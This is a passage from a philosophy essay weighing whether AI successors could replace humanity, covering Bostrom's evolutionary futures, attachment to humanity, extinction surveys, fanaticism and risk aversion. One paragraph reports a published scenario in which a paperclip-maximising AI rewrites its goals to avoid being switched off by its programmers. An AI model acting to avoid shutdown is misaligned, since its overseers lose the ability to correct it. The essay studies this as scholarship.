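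Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that AI starts much further from us than our descendants do. In passages that Hanson quotes, they predict a mechanical mind with a psychology almost completely unlike ours. A child born in 2200 may have strange tastes and beliefs, but she will have a human brain, with a human capacity for joy and boredom, and her culture will have to work with that. An AI learns from human writing without having a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully built it to, but they don't think current methods will produce such a machine.

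Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard cultural change as minor compared with DNA. He thinks culture makes people very pliable, and he doesn't see why it should matter that AI changes faster in calendar time. Over a few centuries, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have the better case, since we can still recognise the grief in poems three thousand years old. Over a hundred thousand years, with people editing their genes and perhaps copying their minds into computers, a shared starting point guarantees much less. Hanson's comparison gives a reason to worry about distant human descendants as well as about AI. It makes AI less worrying only for someone already confident that those descendants will be fine.

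He also rejects the claim that knowing a mind's history doesn't help us predict what it will want. Falk Lieder, a commenter on Hanson's essay, argues that the human taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because brains evolved to detect useful things such as sugar by checking a few features, and anything with those features sets off the same response. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. Both seem right, so we might foresee some of an AI's odd desires and miss the ones that matter most.

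### A fit future with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which it would be no comfort if AI proved better than us at surviving and spreading.

In the first scenario, people copy their minds into computers and compete for work. A copied mind can hire an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. In the end there may be vast networks of modules, cleverer and more intricate than anything alive today, with no consciousness anywhere in them. Bostrom compares these networks to companies, which we value only for what they do for people. He objects to this society because it would have enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it, not because it would run on silicon.

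In his other future, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they might not help minds that compete on output alone.

Bostrom argues that life's progress from microbes to creatures who write music does not justify more trust in evolution, because we would see such a record even if it were a fluke. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the others. Even if the trend has been reliable so far, it could end.

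Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that play will survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry such a burden, and human wit and dancing may serve a similar purpose. But many animal displays attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which would take far fewer resources than an elaborate display. And some displays have little worth in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

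Bostrom uses both futures to undermine the assumption that whatever wins is good, without predicting that either will happen. He also gives a simpler example. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make the result good. This seems decisive against treating persistence as enough. It doesn't refute a weaker version of Hanson's claim, because a successor has to last to do much good, but the most adaptive successor may have no value.

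### Will competition go on shaping values?

Bostrom's futures depend on competition continuing to reward efficiency. Suppose one group of AIs reinvests everything it earns, and its wealth grows by 5% a year. Another group spends some of its income on music and friendship, and its wealth grows by 4.5%. If they start out equally rich, the second group has only about 8% of the total after 500 years, although it is far richer than it was. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, even if nobody robbed the second group, because the first group would use up stars and planets that the second could have put to better use.

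The music lovers could work as hard as their rivals for a million years, save their resources, and play music afterwards. But they would have to check every copy and upgrade of themselves to make sure they still cared about music by then. Rivals who don't mind how their successors turn out can skip these checks and grow faster.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition shapes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. By Assadi's definition, an evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad, and many people today are glad that agriculture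 spread.

Assadi sees three ways to prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage, states could agree among themselves to hold back, or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of succeeding, given that the ones before it have failed, should put that probability at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% or more. To lower it to about 1%, she would have to give each roughly an 80% chance.

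Competition might even change the values of an AI that wants to keep them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers can switch it off, and they won't trust a promise that it will have no reason to keep. So it rewrites its utility function to give real weight to their wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down. Much later it meets thousands of equally powerful AIs, all on the edge of survival. Each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more credible ally or enemy. Eventually they all have almost the same utility function, which is close to the best one for surviving.

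Miller and his co-authors illustrate their argument with a story but don't model how quickly this would happen. The argument also requires that AIs can at least partly observe one another's utility functions. An AI with no serious rivals would have no reason to change its own. But if competition were this fierce, giving a successor good values at the start wouldn't be enough.

People still do most of the selecting among AIs. A commenter on Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI with dogs. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and select against aggression, and companies choose which AIs to develop and release, usually favouring the friendly ones. The comparison is reassuring only while people keep that control, which they would lose by handing the world over to a successor.

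Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could tax mindless efficiency and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. A single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so the remedy risks permanent despotism.

### What would make a successor worthy?

On an impersonal view, AI would be a good successor if the lives in its future were good, whoever led them. Faggella argues for replacement on roughly these grounds. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes as an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. He told the audience that the "flame" of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing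 in the universe. He said that humanity carries it now, but AI might carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

Replacing humanity could count as success only if the successor were conscious. Bostrom thinks minds made of silicon could matter as much as ours, but an AI might outperform us at physics or trade without feeling anything. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter after the symposium that human extinction would be acceptable, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. That can't satisfy someone who values consciousness, since a library also preserves human writing without being conscious.

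Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has a view closer to the evolutionary one. Vox reports that he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Greater intelligence isn't enough to count as success either, because Bostrom's networks of unconscious modules would be more intelligent than we are.

A conscious successor would also need a life worth living. A galaxy full of digital workers who hated their lives would be worse than an empty one. Even a happy successor could have the wrong values. Suppose a single contented AI takes over and turns every star system it reaches into paperclips. Its happiness would have some value, but far less than the galaxy could have supported. For Faggella's argument to work, the successor must want other conscious beings to exist and live well, and must keep wanting this as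 it redesigns itself and competes with rivals.

Suppose AI successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, a 60% chance of good lives if they are conscious, and a 50% chance of keeping good values if both are true. The chance of a worthy successor is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. If every other outcome is worth nothing, a worthy successor's future must be nearly seven times as valuable as the human future it replaces for the two choices to have equal expected value. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours replacement needs similar estimates, and should also allow for outcomes that are worse than nothing.

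Even someone who was sure of all this would have little reason to get rid of people. Humans could keep one of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach and leave the rest to their AI successors, who would lose almost nothing. An impersonal view can easily support creating happy AIs and letting them settle most of the universe, but that almost never requires humans to disappear. Who should be in charge is a more serious conflict, because the successors might make better use of the other star systems if humans had no say.

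### Attachment to humanity

Many people would object to being replaced even by a successor that met every condition. They want there to be human beings, and don't think happier AIs would make up for losing them.

The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. He contrasts this with the idea that we should keep humanity going to produce as many happy lives as possible. On Frick's view, creating a trillion happy AIs wouldn't satisfy our reason to sustain humanity, much as inventing a more elegant language wouldn't give anyone a reason to let Welsh die out.

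Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to continue. People value singing, friendship and family celebrations, and all of these would end with us. This is a good reason to fear an empty world, but a weaker reason to fear replacement by AIs, because they might sing and make friends too. Anyone who uses this argument against successionism must add that they value these things as part of human life.

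Successionists call it prejudice to prefer humans to AI. They argue that this is like preferring one's own race, since both favour a group for a trait that doesn't matter morally. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't think we should let digital minds take over.

One reply is that a preference for humanity could be a permissible attachment, like that of parents to their children. Few parents would let someone replace their children with cleverer, kinder and happier ones, and they don't have to show that their own are objectively better before they refuse. The successionist can answer that people inherit many impulses they ought to resist, including hostility to strangers. She is right that the origin of a preference doesn't settle whether it is justified.

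How people act on the preference matters more. A racist wrongs people who exist, whereas someone who declines to create a successor wrongs nobody, because the successor doesn't exist yet. If conscious AIs did exist, preferring humans would not justify torturing or enslaving them, just as loving your own children doesn't justify hurting your neighbours' children. The comparison with racism therefore fails if people who prefer humans accept that limit.

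Vox's reporter instead replies that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". An impersonal utilitarian would reject that theory of value. The theory also gives a conscious AI an equally good reason to put itself first, so it can't show that humans should win in a conflict between them.

A harder problem is deciding what has to continue. Vox points out that "human" has never been a fixed category, and that farming changed the shape of our jaws. Someone might welcome very different descendants if they emerged gradually, with each generation raising and approving of the next, but reject identical beings that a company built to replace us. These judgments are consistent because an outcome includes how it came about.

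Attachment to humanity fits easily into a utility function. Let h be 1 if humanity continues and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the amount of happiness in the future, whoever feels it. Someone might have the utility function

U = 80 × h + 20 × s / (s + 1)

The second term never reaches 20, so no amount of AI happiness can make up for the loss of humanity. But she doesn't give human survival infinite weight, so she can still satisfy the continuity axiom. A human future with s = 1 is worth 90 to her. She would risk it for a human future of almost unlimited happiness, worth nearly 100, if the chance of equally happy AIs replacing us was below about 12.5%.

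The table compares her with two other people. The first measures success by how many star systems our descendants settle, and the second by total happiness.

| | Utility by descendants | Utility by happiness | Utility with attachment to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive on a modest scale | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Happy AI replaces humans | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Mindless machines replace humans | 20 | 0 | 0 |
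| Nothing survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Build a successor** (50% happy AI, 50% mindless machines) | 14.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| **Don't build one** (90% humans survive, 10% nothing survives) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 |

All three people maximise expected utility, but the first two build the successor and the third doesn't. The first would even prefer mindless machines to happy ones. Like the advisers who chose between policies X and Y, the three disagree only about what is valuable. A successionist therefore can't claim that rational choice supports her view, and someone attached to humanity can reject it without giving up expected utility.

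### Being killed and being gone

AI could replace humanity by killing eight billion people in a week. It could also persuade everyone not to have children, care for the last generation in comfort, and inherit the Earth after about 120 years. Both would leave no humans, but only the first involves mass killing. Philosophers who write about extinction therefore separate how bad it would be for humanity to *go* extinct from how bad it would be for humanity to *be* extinct afterwards.

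Some think that only the way humanity ends matters. They would see nothing bad in its end if people freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, whether or not AI came next. Others think the absence of humans is a further loss. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, because it would prevent so much happiness. Happy successors could make up for that lost happiness, which would answer Sidgwick's objection but not Frick's.

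A third group thinks it would be better if there were no humans. Most still oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

However good our AI successors were, they could make up only for our absence. The people an AI killed would still lose the rest of their lives, and anyone who saw it coming would know that nobody they loved would outlive them. Someone who ranks outcomes by total happiness might think that a galaxy of happy successors outweighs eight billion deaths. She could still hold that nobody may kill to bring that about, because people have a right not to be killed, whatever comes afterwards.

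### How people judge extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second war destroys humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Other participants answered versions in which the catastrophe struck zebras, or made people sterile without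 killing them. Some read a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and others read that any survivors would eventually have a very long and wonderful future.

The table shows the share of people asked the second question who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater. The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

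| | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when the question gives no further information. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims. Going from no deaths to 80% of people dying adds four times as many immediate deaths as going from 80% to everyone. The British answers to the sterility version support this explanation, because many more people thought extinction uniquely bad when nobody was killed. In the American sample, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

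The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect. People seem to care about what extinction would prevent once they hear it described, which is roughly what an impersonal view predicts. But the promised future is also a human one, so someone attached to humanity would give the same answer.

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In another American sample of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called it bad when the only other choice was "not bad". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also let people answer that extinction within the next 100 years would be good, or neither good nor bad. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% called it bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. In each sample, 21% to 27% chose neither, and 6% to 9% thought it would be good.

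Participants thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but on average they considered even painless extinction bad. So most people seem to object to more than the killing.

These surveys were about extinction in general and didn't describe a world where happy AIs live on after us, so they don't show how many people are successionists. The reasons participants endorsed in Coleman and colleagues' study are suggestive, though. Among the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress and our duty to protect future generations. AI successors might preserve much of the progress by keeping our science and adding to it. Whether they could satisfy the duty depends on whether future generations have to be human.

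## Must a maximiser chase tiny probabilities of enormous value?

There could be an enormous number of future people. If they count, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies that number by whatever chance an act has of bringing them into existence. Suppose one option is certain to produce a good worth 1, while another has a one-in-10²⁰ chance of producing a good worth 10³⁰ and otherwise produces nothing. The second has an expected value of 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰, so she chooses it, even though she is far more likely to win a national lottery twice in a row, with a single ticket each time, than to get the larger good.

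If a certain good is worth v, a gamble with probability p of winning a prize has the higher expected value whenever the prize is worth more than v / p. If utility has no upper limit, there is always such a prize. An unbounded utility function therefore leads to fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater good. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require fanaticism, because they allow utility to have an upper limit. People usually arrive at fanaticism because they believe that each additional happy life adds the same value, however many there already are.

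### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives. The player has a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4 and an eighth chance of 8, so the expected number is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, but a player who maximises the expected number of lives would give up any finite number of them for a single game. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the game is worth only as much as 4 lives for certain. But the problem returns if the prizes grow so fast that their logarithms double with each toss, and a similar change to the prizes recreates it for any utility function without a ceiling.

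Kosonen describes a money pump for someone who values the game this highly. This person owns a slightly better version, which gives one extra life whatever happens. Once she learns what she has won, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new St Petersburg game, because she values the game above any finite prize. She foresees this and prefers her better version to the ordinary game, so she pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, although she could have kept what she had for free. As with Gustafsson's dean, it doesn't matter that nobody will ever make her these offers.

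In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Pascal could refuse if a promise ten times as large were always at most a tenth as believable, but it is hard to see why his confidence should keep falling that fast. A reputation for paying would presumably attract more muggers. A contributor to the online discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* suspects that a maximiser could escape by taking more account of strategic interaction, but has no concrete proposal.

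### Dyson's Wager

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor deciding how to use $2,000. She can give it to a malaria charity, which would certainly prevent one death, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that positronium could store and process information. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers might run blissful minds forever. The chance that her donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager. The original version promises infinitely many lives, but a maximiser would also fund the research for a large enough finite number.

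Wilkinson admits that he finds it counterintuitive to chase tiny probabilities of enormous value, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but the fact that people ignore 1% risks is weak evidence that they are also wrong to ignore a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

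His first argument for fanaticism doesn't assume that anyone should maximise expected value. He starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. If we multiply the chance by 0.999999 again and increase the number of lives enough, the result seems better still. After about 46 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10²⁰. If each option is better than the one before, transitivity implies that the last is better than the first, which is what the fanatic believes.

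The argument needs only transitivity and what Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, the principle that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional fall in its probability. He concedes that a critic might reject Minimal Tradeoffs and find that less strange than fanaticism.

### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a similar chain to set up a three-way choice. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers her a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

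| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

If she accepts every trade, she almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

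- Recklessness: for any certain good, some prize is large enough that an arbitrarily tiny chance of it is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: the theory's ranking of prospects breaks the transitivity axiom.

Someone who rejects transitivity can approve every trade and still say that the last ticket is no better than the first. If she thinks the last ticket is worse, her preferences are circular, and the devil can charge her to swap it for the first ticket and then repeat the trades.

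Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity is worse than it looks, even though she could happily stop at 10 billion years. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Imagine a machine that saves 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, and the ticket has a 10% chance of winning. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The engineer then redesigns it to save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 redesigns, a winning ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if the machine works and nobody if it malfunctions, so the chance of saving that many is 9.9%. Anyone who holds the timid theory has to reject at least one of the redesigns, even though each makes the machine save ten times as many people if it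 works and only one fewer if it malfunctions.

### The other costs of rejecting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that critics of fanaticism face worse problems than giving up Minimal Tradeoffs. Suppose a critic would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people, but wouldn't give up saving a million lives for the same chance of anything, however good. Multiplying every number of lives in the first choice by a million produces a choice of the second kind, so her verdict changes when only the scale does. Wilkinson finds this absurd if every life has the same value.

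She could avoid the inconsistency by refusing the one-in-a-billion chance however small the certain benefit is. But Wilkinson shows that there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Changing a probability by an amount nobody could measure might then matter more than billions of lives.

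Wilkinson next updates an old objection to averageism, the view that a world is better when the average life in it is better. On that view, whether you should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. He thinks critics of fanaticism must also let remote events affect their choices, even when they can't change those events.

He relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost every decision theorist accepts that we should prefer the dominating option. A small version of an example from Kosonen's essay shows how uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere can create dominance. Someone draws one of five tickets. The safe option creates one happy life whatever the ticket, and the risky option creates four happy lives on ticket 1 or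 2 and none otherwise. The same draw determines how many happy lives there are on a distant planet.

| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the distant planet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The safe totals, from lowest to highest, are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the risky totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. All five tickets are equally likely, so the risky option dominates. With 1,000,002 tickets, the same construction makes a one-in-500,001 chance of creating 1,000,001 lives dominate the certainty of creating one. If the distant planet is irrelevant to our choice, the risky option must be better even without it, which is fanaticism. A critic of fanaticism who accepts dominance must therefore let her uncertainty about the planet affect her choice.

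In Wilkinson's own version, the uncertainty is about the past and is independent of the gamble. Suppose a critic doesn't know how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, and this uncertainty makes the risky option dominate. She could find out through years of archaeology. If past events make no difference to her ranking once she knows about them, she is sure that she will no longer think the risky option better, whatever she discovers. But she has to prefer it until she does the research.

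These problems are serious, but the principle that distant events don't matter has problems too. Kosonen reports an argument from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell in which tosses of one dime decide two St Petersburg games, one on Earth and one on a distant planet. Each game has a half chance of yielding 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on, and the two always yield the same number. Russell replaces them with two games that also depend on a penny. If the penny lands heads, the game on Earth yields one life and the other yields twice the original prize minus one. If it lands tails, the two swap. Each new game has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7 and so on, so it is worse than the game it replaced. If distant events never mattered, making each game worse would have to make the pair worse, but the pair yields the same total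 as before.

A fanatic can limit the principle to games that don't depend on each other, but she then has to justify the limit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues more generally that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only implausible versions of the moderate view, and that fanatics share the remaining difficulties. This seems right about the problems that infinite games cause, but it is less convincing about the chain of trades, which a fanatic can accept in full.

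### Putting a ceiling on utility

A maximiser can avoid fanaticism if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose the dying woman values y years of happy life at y / (y + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Accepting the sixth trade gives her a 99.4% chance of a million years, with an expected utility of about 0.9930. The seventh would give her a 99.3% chance of ten million years, with an expected utility of about 0.9929, so she stops. This seems sensible, since a million years would already give her almost as much utility as any longer life could.

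The same function is harder to accept for whole populations. Suppose an adviser values a future with N happy lives at N / (N + 10¹²). A future with 10¹⁵ lives is worth about 0.999 and one with 10¹⁸ is worth 0.999999. She values them almost equally, although the second has a thousand times as many happy lives. She wouldn't exchange the first for the second at even a 0.11% risk of extinction. If her scale has a similar floor for suffering, she should accept a 99.9% chance of making a terrible world a thousand times worse for a 0.1% chance of ending the suffering in it. Her choices may also depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, as with MacAskill and Assadi's aliens.

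Small changes in probability can still matter a great deal when utility has a ceiling. Suppose she expects 10¹⁸ future lives unless humanity goes extinct, which she thinks is 1% likely. Saving one life for certain would add about 10⁻¹² to the value of an otherwise empty future and almost nothing to the value of a full one, so it raises her expected utility by about 10⁻¹⁴. Reducing the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹³ raises her expected utility by about 10⁻¹³, so she prefers that to saving the life.

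### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating very small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Under this rule, Pascal would not have to hand over his wallet. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple rule's answers depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Ten more years of happy life might be 50% likely, but those years could unfold in countless ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, so applying the rule to each one would mean ignoring the ten years altogether.

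They suggest a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It sets aside only the very best and very worst results of each option, say the top and bottom 0.01%, and uses them only to break ties. How we describe the outcomes then makes no difference. But any rule with such a threshold fails to account for how small risks add up. Suppose a government ignores any risk of extinction below 1 in 10,000 and considers 10,000 projects one at a time, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone. It ignores the risk each time, and if all the projects go ahead, humanity has about a 39% chance of dying out. The government could assess the projects together, but its decision would then depend on how it grouped them. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps.

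### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Christian Tarsney defends a view that requires much less of a rational person than expected value theory does. She must avoid stochastically dominated options, including ones she could reach only through a series of choices. But she may have a bounded utility function, or decline to rank some long shots against safe options, so she need not fund positronium research just because its possible value is enormous.

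This view still supports many long shots, for the reason the five tickets illustrated. We are deeply uncertain about how much value exists beyond our influence. Nobody knows even roughly how many animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on balance. Tarsney proves that when this background uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value dominates, unless the case for it depends on a small enough chance of a large enough prize.

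Under plausible assumptions, a long shot at a vast prize dominates a certain benefit roughly when its chance of success is greater than the benefit divided by the spread of the background value. Tarsney measures this spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the spread is worth a trillion human lives, a long shot dominates saving one life for certain when its chance of success is above about one in a trillion. Below that, the agent may choose either option.

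On Tarsney's view, someone who learned more about prehistoric fish might no longer have to take a gamble, which is the problem Wilkinson describes. The view's conclusions about long shots also depend on adding up the welfare of every creature that ever lives, which many people won't do. Where neither option dominates, the view may give no guidance. Even so, these problems seem easier to accept than being unable to refuse Pascal's mugger, because the view doesn't require anyone to act on a tiny probability just because someone has named a large enough prize.

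### Small risks and small contributions

The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that one person prevents it. People who dislike fanaticism sometimes confuse the two and dismiss existential risk altogether. Asteroids more than ten kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact this century is about one in 1.5 million, before we consider what astronomers know about particular asteroids. Someone who ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes would ignore this risk, but not a catastrophe with a probability of 5%.

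Someone can reject every fanatical gamble and still think a government should reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose it can cut that risk from 5% to 4%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the cut saves 80 million of them in expectation, without counting anyone in the future. The case for acting also survives a ceiling on utility. If extinction is worth 0 and survival 100, the cut is worth one point, so a guaranteed benefit would have to be worth at least one point to match it.

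The objection has more force against a donor with $3,500, roughly the cost of saving a life by funding vitamin A supplements in poor countries. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar helps equally, her $3,500 lowers it by 3.5 in 10 billion. Although that reduction is tiny, it saves about 2.8 of the people now alive in expectation, so she doesn't need to assume an astronomically large future to justify the donation.

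On a more cautious estimate, the donor does have to rely on a tiny probability of saving an enormous future. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie suggested that $250 billion could cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology by at least 1% of its current level. If that risk is 0.1% this century, $3,500 lowers it by about 1.4 in 10 trillion and saves roughly a thousandth of a present life in expectation. To match the vitamin supplements, extinction would have to mean the loss of more than about seven trillion lives. Bostrom relies on the same combination of a tiny probability and an enormous future when he argues that cutting existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ is worth more than a billion lives.

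With a background spread of a trillion lives, Todd's estimate passes Tarsney's test and the cautious one fails. Tarsney thinks the real spread is probably large enough, and the optimistic estimates plausible enough, that such donations dominate saving one life. This guess is reasonable, but the answer depends on figures nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

The donor might prefer a simple rule of never giving up a large enough certain benefit for a small enough change in risk. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that this rule would lead her to accept a series of changes that returns her to where she started, even though she considers each one an improvement. Suppose she would always rather add one happy life for certain than keep a 0.1% chance of any greater good. Imagine 1,000 equally likely possible worlds, each containing many happy lives. She accepts a change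 that adds one life in all of them but removes 1,000 lives from the first. She then accepts the same change for each of the others in turn. After 1,000 changes, each possible world has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000.

Todd's $100 billion equals about 29 million donations of $3,500. If every donor withheld her contribution because it seemed too small to matter, they would lose the whole percentage point. A donor therefore can't dismiss her contribution just because it is small, but she can ask how much its value depends on the size of the future.

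In Tarsney's most extreme example, you may at any moment be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity, even though you feel well. Someone who multiplies that minuscule chance by the value of a large enough future might have to avoid restaurants forever and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney's view doesn't require this, because the precautions would reduce the risk too little, relative to the sacrifice they involve, for dominance to apply.

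## Is it rational to be averse to risk when extinction is at stake?

Reducing the risk of extinction makes very good futures more likely, but it usually makes very bad ones more likely too, since humanity has to survive to reach either. Someone who dislikes risk might therefore hesitate to do it. Whether this is rational depends partly on the kind of risk aversion, because expected utility theory allows one kind and forbids another.

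### Diminishing utility and risk weighting

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these are equally likely. She chooses Shapwick Heath.

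She might choose it because each new species pleases her less than the one before. If the first 49 are worth 49 to her and the next 51 only 30, Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 79 = 39.5, so she should go to Shapwick Heath. This is diminishing utility, which concerns how good the outcomes are and is consistent with expected utility theory.

But suppose, as Pettigrew does, that her hundredth species would please her as much as her first. Leighton Moss then has an expected utility of 50, and Shapwick Heath has 49. If she still prefers Shapwick Heath, the safe reserve, she must be giving the worse result at Leighton Moss more weight than its probability of a half. Expected utility theory rules this out because such weighting violates the independence axiom, as Allais's choices do.

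### Buchak's formula

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the leading theory that permits Sheila's choice, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. To value an option, Sheila starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then moves up through the better outcomes one at a time, and at each step adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and pₖ is the probability of getting at least uₖ, the option's value is

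REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

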